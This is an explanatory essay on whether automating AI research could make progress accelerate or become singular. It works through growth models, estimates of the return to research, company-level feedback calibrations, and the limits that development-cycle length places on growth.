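The last few percent of human work matter more when AI keeps getting faster. Suppose AI's speed doubles with each generation, from 10 times human speed to 20, 40 and 80. If people still do 5% of the work, research runs at about 7, 10, 14 and 16 times the old pace, and it can never pass 20 times. With no human work left, it runs at 10, 20, 40 and 80 times. This is the best reason to treat full automation as a special case. However, the example assumes that AI's speed keeps doubling and doesn't explain why it would.

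The share *s* refers to people's former working time, so we can't infer it from the amount of code that AI writes. If AI instantly writes 80% of the code for Tarn's project, it saves 32 of the 40 days of coding, and the whole project goes about 1.5 times faster. But using AI can also create new work. According to Der Spiegel (2026), developers still have to check AI-written code line by line, because it too often contains made-up elements that don't work. If checking took 12 days, the speed-up would fall to 1.25 times.

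### How firm the limit is

The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of tasks, but researchers would run more experiments if each one took less work. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a brilliant researcher using many automated juniors to test ideas in ways that are impossible now. A project that once tried three variants of an idea might try three hundred. The formula would still count this as one project, so it can understate the gain.

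However, people usually do the most valuable work first, so the extra experiments may be worth much less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The lower value of the extra work may be one reason for this gap.

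The effect also depends on whether a company can replace slow human tasks with more of the fast automated ones. If Tarn can't tell which of a hundred ideas is good, it could try all of them and do without much of the researcher's judgement. That works for ideas that a small experiment can settle, but badly for ideas that need a large training run. Deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing was one of the tasks at which AI agents failed in a test described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Ball adds that companies divide computing power between research directions through internal politics as well as scientific judgement, and he expects this to be much harder to automate than coding.

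The formula gives the length of one project, but a company's yearly output also depends on what its staff do with the time they save. With AI ten times as fast, Tarn's researcher is idle for 8 of the project's 28 days. If she spends those days on other projects, she can finish five times as many projects a year as she used to, though each still takes 28 days. This helps less when each project builds on the results of the previous one.

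Suppose that Tarn's staff are specialists. Of its 1,000 researchers, 800 design, code and run experiments, while 200 choose questions and judge results. If the 800 leave when AI takes over their tasks, each project finishes sooner, but Tarn completes no more projects per year because the remaining 200 can't handle more than before. If the 800 start choosing questions and judging results instead, Tarn has five times as many people doing that work and can complete up to five times as many projects. They could also split a single project between them and finish it in less than 20 days. But good programmers are not always good judges of research, and five people rarely choose a question five times as fast as one.

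### The same limit in growth theory

Economists have studied a similar problem in the economy as a whole. A theme of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, is that essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold growth back, however good we get at everything else. This is a version of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the model, *A* is the stock of ideas, *E* is research effort, and new ideas appear at the rate

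d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ × *E*

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries make research more productive if φ is positive, but if it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more effort. Research effort combines many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people.

How well one task can replace another depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. Aghion and colleagues assume a value below one, so that some replacement is possible but every task remains essential. If machines become ever more plentiful while AI does a fixed share *s* of the tasks, the equations imply that research effort can grow by a factor of at most

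(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and the researchers all move to the tasks that are left. With σ at zero, this is the simple formula again. With σ at one half, the limit is the square of the simple one, so it is 25 times at 80% automation and 400 times at 95%. It disappears altogether as σ approaches one. Five times at 80% is therefore the strictest limit the model allows, and a modest ability to replace judgement with experiments would raise it a great deal.

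Even a large increase in research effort need not change long-run growth. In the model, if φ is below one and automation stops after AI has taken over some tasks, the stock of ideas grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate. The stock is permanently larger than it would have been without that automation.

Aghion and colleagues also consider automation that never stops. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year. People do 50% of the tasks after one year, 25% after two, and less than 0.1% after ten. A fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so research effort on each of those tasks keeps rising. In the long run, growth settles at a constant percentage rate instead of exploding, even though human work shrinks towards zero as the popular argument requires.

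### Full automation without an explosion

Once AI does every research task, the people in the model no longer limit anything. Aghion and colleagues give a simple version in which the ideas themselves supply the research effort, much as better software would give a company more automated researchers on the same chips:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 + φ)

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. If φ is 0.5, it reaches 4 after one year, 16 after a year and a half, and infinity after two years. If φ is −0.5, it reaches 2.25 after one year and only 4 after two, by which time the growth rate has halved. Humans do none of the research in either case, and the difference comes entirely from whether past discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder.

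Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find suggests a low φ. Aghion and colleagues add that this may be partly because human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb far more of what is known might avoid this problem. But if the easy ideas have run out, AI would be short of them too.

Ball gives a range of possibilities for AI research, citing a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that individual companies improve their efficiency by something like 400% a year with human researchers. With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, the yearly gain might rise to 4,000%. If people had already been finding most of the practical improvements, the yearly gain might only double to 800%, or rise by a fifth to 480%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but their wide range shows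 how little we can infer from the size of an automated workforce alone.

Some tasks may also remain slow after AI has taken them over. Aghion and colleagues note that computing became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the gains in computing. This suggests that one very fast input may not transform everything else, although AI research relies on computing far more than the economy as a whole does. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam thinks that even fully autonomous self-improvement might not run away, because the feedback may be too weak.

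### An explosion with people still involved

Full automation may not be necessary either. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, output can go to infinity in a finite time while people still do much of the work. In their example, machines do half the tasks in research and half in the production of goods, and φ is one half. Output then becomes infinite if doubling the stock of ideas raises it by more than about 41%. The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in their published proof, but the result stands. With an elasticity above one, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without automation, because researchers aren't an essential input. Since nothing like this has happened, an elasticity below one seems more plausible for research as a whole.

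This example also relies on people investing part of their output in more machines. It describes a loop through the whole economy, including the factories that make hardware, so it doesn't show that software alone could cause an explosion while people still did half the research.

The finite kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues describe would need much less automation. Fitting a year's progress into a month requires progress to be 12 times faster, which the simple formula allows once AI does about 92% of the work, if AI is fast enough. Progress can start to speed up well before that. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found faster progress at Anthropic while AI still could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

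### Scales of autonomy

A company where AI does 95% of the work could be close to an intelligence explosion or far from one, depending on which tasks make up the other 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks anyone who claims that AI is improving itself autonomously to specify how much people are still involved and in which tasks.

In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion is close to Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, and as far as anyone knows, it has never happened with any technology. Ball tells the two apart by asking who specifies the tasks. He sees ample public evidence of weak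 recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

By this test, Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and OpenAI's claim to have built an automated "research intern" both describe weak recursion, since people at both companies still give the directions. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that some observers see such uses of AI as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more mundane. Ball's term fits both views, because weak recursion can produce either very rapid or ordinary progress.

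Two categories leave little room for cases in between, such as an AI system that chooses its own experiments but not the goal they serve. A September 2026 paper by scientists in China, on what it would take to create "the last AI built by humans", uses five levels, which Live Science describes in *Could AI ever build itself?* People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems get better at finding their own weaknesses and deciding what to do about them, and eventually they improve the way they make improvements. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says that because responsibility passes to AI gradually, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

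*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal without a working system, ranks systems by what they change rather than by how much people are still involved. Its scale runs from a single answer, through the system's memory, skills and prompts, to the model's numerical settings, and finally to the procedure that produces the improvements. An AI system that adjusts a model's settings would rank near the top of this scale even if people made every important decision.

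The highest level is also the hardest to verify. Suppose one of Tarn's models invents a new procedure for choosing experiments, and its successor gets a higher benchmark score. That score alone can't show whether the improvement came from the new procedure, extra chips or a better starting model. To find out, Tarn would have to run the comparison described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), using the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same resources and checking which produced better improvements afterwards.

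In October 2026, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a taxonomy of AI's contributions to its own improvement. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system AI companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also list what the leading companies don't systematically report: the share of research they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. The last would be the most informative, because a company could automate nearly all its coding while every useful idea still came from its staff.

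### What the word "self" leaves out

Some critics think "self-improvement" is the wrong description. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. He argues that every improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement of what counts as better. Automatic checks provide a good signal in programming and mathematics, but he sees no equally good one for the other parts of research. Agents that are copies of one model also tend to settle on the same ideas, which he compares to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker.

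The comparison fits a model that learns only from its own opinions, but it fits AI research less well because experiments bring in outside information. If a model predicts that a training method will work and the method fails, the failed run is new evidence. Salvaggio's point about judgement is stronger. Experiments give clear answers to narrow questions, but deciding which questions are worth asking takes judgement. If he is right, AI will take over the choosing and judging in Tarn's project last, and the days spent on that work limit the project's speed.

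Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that an AI can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training, improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He called the idea that AI will just start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense".

Genewein and colleagues had already given a partial answer by explaining in a footnote that the "self" means only that the process acts on itself, so "auto-improvement" would do equally well. On this reading, the term doesn't imply that an AI system is independent of everyone else. People might mine the metals, build the chips and run the power stations while AI did all the research, and the feedback could still accelerate. Bentley's hardware condition is therefore too strict as a test of whether research has become automatic, but it remains a good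 reason to doubt that the process could go on indefinitely without human help.

A company's count of its researchers may leave out the people who write training examples or grade models' answers, because they often work for contractors. But producing data and evaluating models are part of AI research. If Tarn dismissed all 1,000 researchers and still paid thousands of people to supply and grade its data, it would not have fully automated its research, and the speed of those people would still limit its progress.

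Real-world testing can limit progress even when no people work on the research. A model that gives medical advice may need trials with patients, who take just as long to recover however fast the AI works. That time belongs with the human work in the formula, because AI can't shorten it. The problem is smaller for a model built mainly to write code and run machine-learning experiments, since a computer can do much of the testing. An AI system could therefore improve quickly at AI research while its usefulness in medicine grew much more slowly.

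## How strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate

Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement adds to research and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists usually compare the two with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Jones used *A* for the technology of a whole economy, while work on AI uses it for algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* grows, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

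The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work and all have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed staff improves *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by about 29% each time *A* doubles. Aghion and colleagues used the same equation without λ and wrote φ for 1 − β.

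Whenever β is above zero, a fixed human staff makes smaller and smaller percentage gains each year, so steady growth needs a growing staff. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the return to research, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If a company doubles its cumulative research, its algorithms become four times as efficient when *r* is 2 and about 1.4 times as efficient when *r* is 0.5.

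### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI has taken over all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. If researchers halve the compute that an AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Research labour is therefore the compute available, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate of *A* is now proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being greater than 1, this rate rises as *A* rises, and the equation leads to singular growth. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ passes β but otherwise generally differs from the *r* used here.

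Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 of the time of the last. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.857, *r* is 0.7 and each takes about 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes one month, the later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 |
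| 5th | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| 10th | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| 20th | 0.27 | 30 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half months in the first case and 25 months in the second. The two cases differ much less at the start. Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency rises about a hundredfold in the first year, so progress that is slowing can still be very fast if it starts fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates this loop with fixed compute, therefore uses separate parameters for the initial speed-up from automation and the return to research.

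*r* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. If AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1, and with *r* still at 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last instead of 20%.

Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* allows AI researchers to become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only for the effect of AI labour, because the equation also leaves out any other inputs that research might run short of.

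### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody can yet observe AI research done without people, so estimates of *r* come from research done by people. They compare how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted the playing strength of successive versions between 2013 and 2024 into compute savings. They measured research effort by the number of tests that the project's volunteers and developers ran each day. Their best fit put λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Chess software therefore probably falls short of the threshold, but the data do not rule out an *r* of 1.

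A cruder method divides the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of its testing (23% a year), which gives a very different answer, 2.4. This method works well only when both have grown steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to judge positions.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years or decades. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on each subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, from about 0.03 to 38, and narrowed it using a single observation per field.

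| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Middle estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs, not how much compute. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and logic solvers have the least in common with current AI. Erdil and colleagues had only one observation per field, so they could not test whether Jones's equation fitted at all. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, still uses their results to set a default return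 of 1.25, though it allows for wide uncertainty.

Counting authors may also be the wrong way to measure effort. A field can advance because of ideas from neighbouring fields or more computing power, and a count of authors misses both. Fast progress may also increase the number of authors, since it draws people into a field.

Erdil and colleagues found the same weakness in the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, a 2020 study of the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Fitting Jones's equation to the study's data gave an *r* of about 0.25, far below the threshold. But the data were weak evidence that the number of researchers affects progress at all, because an equation without that effect fitted almost as well. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other fields in the study, including computer chips, one of Thorstad's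 main examples. This weakens the case that ideas are getting steeply harder to find, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

Anson Ho returned to the question with Parker Whitfill in 2025. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fell on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. They also found serious problems with the measures of research effort and results.

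### From past software to automated research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, started from estimates by Erdil and colleagues to consider what *r* would be for AI research as a whole. They also gave a rough estimate of *r* for algorithms in general, about 4, because the median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

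They then raised their estimate to account for progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Developers also improve models after pretraining and make them run faster, which might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again. Overall, they put *r* at roughly 1 to 4.

But the researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments, the data overstate the effect of research labour, and *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore reduced their best guess to about 0.5 to 2. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one when *r* is 0.5, and about 0.7 times as long when *r* is 2.

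They considered it "at least decently likely" that fully automated research would accelerate on fixed hardware. Their range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it gives little support for leaning either way. The ends of the range also depend on adjustments based on their judgment rather than on measurement. Most of the underlying data concern the compute needed to train a system, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

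*r* must eventually fall to zero, whatever its value today, because fixed hardware can support only so much intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to lie just above the first systems that can do all AI research. People keep gaining from larger populations and greater specialisation, and training an AI system takes far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If Eth and Davidson are right, *r* could stay above 1 through many doublings before falling.

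So far, *r* has applied to AI that does every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, instead models AI that takes over a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. In this model, progress accelerates only if two separate returns are both above 1. The efficiency return is how many times the supply of AI labour doubles each time research effort doubles. The capability return is how many times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

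A company needs its AI both to become more efficient and to become able to do more tasks. With greater efficiency alone, the company still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If its AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more of them.

The study estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. Growth accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew values from the uncertain ranges. It never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but accelerated in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model ignores possible shortages of compute for experiments or training, so the overall probability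 of acceleration is probably lower than 49%.

### A condition for companies that still employ people

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough at companies today, where people still do much of the work. Their condition for acceleration, published in September 2026, uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a shop sells 2% less bread when it raises the price by 1%, the elasticity of sales to price is −2.

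Suppose a company makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model is somewhat more capable, the better model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. If this last gain is more than 1%, progress accelerates. The condition is therefore

*r* × *e*₁ × *e*₂ > 1

where *e*₁ is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability and *e*₂ is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. When AI does all the research and its labour is simply *C* × *A*, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. In that case *e*₁ × *e*₂ equals 1, and the condition is the earlier one, that *r* must be greater than 1.

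To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. They treat every point as the same proportional step, so *e*₁ becomes the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

One published estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and the leading companies' staff and stocks of chips have also grown roughly threefold a year. Since efficiency and research effort grew at about the same rate, the return to research effort, *r*, is about 1.

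For *e*₂, they compare the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points, which makes the elasticity about 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The product then passes 1 if *e*₁ is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

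Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence on how much each extra point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity, so they estimated it from a survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers had meanwhile reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, produces that uplift.

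### How much weight the calibration can bear

On these figures, the feedback was about 60% as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% per point. Uplift on human tasks also tends to exceed the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. The engineers' estimates come from the system card of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they don't correspond exactly to the 16 points.

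But the average may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total increase would still have been about fourfold, but the newest models would already have been at the threshold. The calibration predates METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

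The 15% is no firmer than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the threshold changes greatly depending on which of them is right. The following figures keep the other assumptions the same:

| Growth in efficiency per year | *r* | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
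| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The most recent estimate, tenfold, covers all stages of training rather than pretraining alone. If it is correct, a 9% gain per point is already enough for acceleration. However, research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate *r* by dividing one growth rate by another, the method that overstated Stockfish's return threefold.

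Another way to estimate *e*₁ is from a company's spending. If the company divides its budget sensibly, an input that takes 20% of the budget has an elasticity of about 0.2. Older estimates suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35% more copies of the AI. How much research gains from that point depends on the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. By this method, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on them to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no figures for the actual share but think it is still low. This supports their view that the feedback was too weak, though the estimate of a point's worth comes from combining two separate studies of earlier models.

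The three elasticities can also change during an acceleration. Suppose training has two costly parts and AI can improve only one. As that part becomes cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and further improvements hardly matter. Efficiency gains can also have a fixed limit. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Such limits would produce the temporary spurts of growth that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

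An acceleration might also remain narrow, as Chalmers's argument about programming allows. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer. The ECI could therefore overstate or understate gains in the abilities that AI research needs.

The calibration and the 49% figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* are compatible because the calibration is about how strong the feedback is now, while the 49% figure is about which way growth eventually moves as AI takes over more tasks. A company could be below the threshold now and pass it later without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

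### The missing company data

AI companies could replace several of these guesses with measurements. They know how much compute they used to train each model, but outsiders have only uncertain estimates for models since 2024. Publishing those figures would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* identifies as the most useful number to learn. In its simulations, knowing this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

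Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI researchers. Economists could use these shares to weight the growth of each input and estimate research effort better. Headcounts are a poor substitute because they include sales and office staff.

The most direct way to measure *e*₁ would be for a company to randomly give some research teams a new model, leave others with the previous one, and compare how much each group achieved. This would measure the value of extra capability, whereas most uplift studies compare working with AI to working without it. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produced.

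Companies could learn about the role of compute by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be less reliable than an experiment, but they could still help because existing research on how far labour can replace compute is inconclusive.

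### When revenue buys more compute

A company with better models can also earn more money and buy more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop using a method from a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The method covers every input that builds up over time, including algorithms, data and each kind of compute. It combines the effects of each input on the growth of every other into one number. Growth accelerates if that number is greater than 1.

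For AI, the condition for acceleration depends on the sum of three parts. The first is the software loop, whose strength is determined by the three elasticities. The second is spending revenue on training compute and data, which make models more capable directly. The third is spending revenue on experiments and AI researchers, which improve algorithms. Because the parts add up, progress could accelerate even if each were too weak alone. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the other two need to add only 0.4 to reach 1.

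If the extra money went only on training compute, then with *e*₂ at 6.5, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 6%. Nobody has measured how much a point does raise revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the full condition for future work. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth may come from new customers for existing models rather than from better models. Investors also pay for most of the companies' expansion, so spending depends more on what they expect AI to earn than on what it earns now.

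The same loop could run through the whole economy, but at present it looks weak there. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Also, one company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if all its competitors do the same, part of the money goes into higher prices instead of more chips.

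Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the software loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. But the loop through training compute could accelerate progress even if no one finds a better algorithm.

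## How the length of a development cycle limits the growth

In Jones's equation, every gain in efficiency feeds back into research immediately, but real AI research goes in cycles. Researchers need months to turn an idea into a model, and the model can't help with the next idea until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one cycle of this feedback loop its generation time, by analogy with the average age at which parents have children. His main result is that capabilities can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each cycle.

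### Growth between exponential and singular

If the speed of growth is proportional to a power of *A*, as in Jones's equation, then any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Other equations separate the two. Ord's example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

This would apply if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of *A*, because they learned a little from one another's work. The percentage growth rate of *A* would then rise without limit, but *A* would never reach infinity.

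Suppose three quantities start at 10 and reach 100 after a year. The first grows exponentially, so it reaches 1,000 after two years and 10,000 after three. The second grows at a speed proportional to *A* log *A*, where *A* is its current value. Its growth is doubly exponential: the number of zeros doubles every year, so it reaches 10,000 after two years and 100 million after three. The third grows at a speed proportional to *A*² and reaches infinity about six weeks after it passes 100.

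To find out whether an equation gives singular growth, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes. If *f*(*A*) is the speed of growth at level *A*, the total time to infinity is

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

from the starting level upwards. With *A*², the later gains take so little time that the total is finite. With *A* log *A*, every doubling of the number of zeros takes another year and there is no last doubling, so the total is infinite.

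Ord concedes that few equations of this kind produce growth between exponential and singular. A little duplicated effort, or a slight increase in the difficulty of research, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. But when improvements arrive in cycles, growth is normally faster than exponential without being singular.

### Cycles of fixed and shrinking length

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If growth is continuous, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, *A* rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. *A* is then finite at every date, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. *A* also stays finite if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

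Singular growth therefore requires cycles to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first cycle takes six months and the later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, a thousand cycles take about 45 months and a million take about 86. The total rises without limit, so growth is never singular. The condition on the gains is much easier to meet. They only have to add up to an unlimited amount, so the same small gain in every cycle is enough. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when it meets both conditions, so even huge gains can't compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly.

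Suppose the first cycle at Tarn, the invented company, takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last. The cycles take 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, the cycles stop getting shorter after about eight, 25 months from the start. By month 30, Tarn has completed about 13 cycles.

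Growth after that depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle adds the same amount, progress becomes linear, and if each adds the same percentage, it becomes exponential. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is still faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Even exponential growth can be extremely fast. If each cycle makes Tarn's algorithms 50% more efficient, efficiency grows 2.25-fold a year when cycles take six months and about 130-fold a year when they take one month.

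Ord finds a constant percentage improvement per cycle quite plausible, and he uses it to sketch an explosion in several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It accelerates while AI shortens the cycles, becomes a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as the systems approach some limit on intelligence or efficiency. He doesn't think these limits would make the process safe, since research at a steady ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

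During the acceleration, it would be hard to tell whether capabilities were on course to become infinite at a finite date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might look like they were, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capabilities stay finite at every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. The delay determines how soon a runaway process becomes visible, and a process just past the threshold for runaway growth may look like ordinary acceleration.

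### What fills a cycle

The minimum length of a development cycle depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to design better pretraining, and seconds to design a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The fastest cycles are also narrow, so an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

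Each development cycle for a new model includes experiments, a training run, evaluation and deployment. AI can write the code for experiments and analyse the results much faster than people, but the experiments still need time on chips. It can also run automated tests on the finished model, but any checks by people take as long as before. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. A company can use the model in its own research before releasing it, so the delay before it speeds up work on the next model can be shorter.

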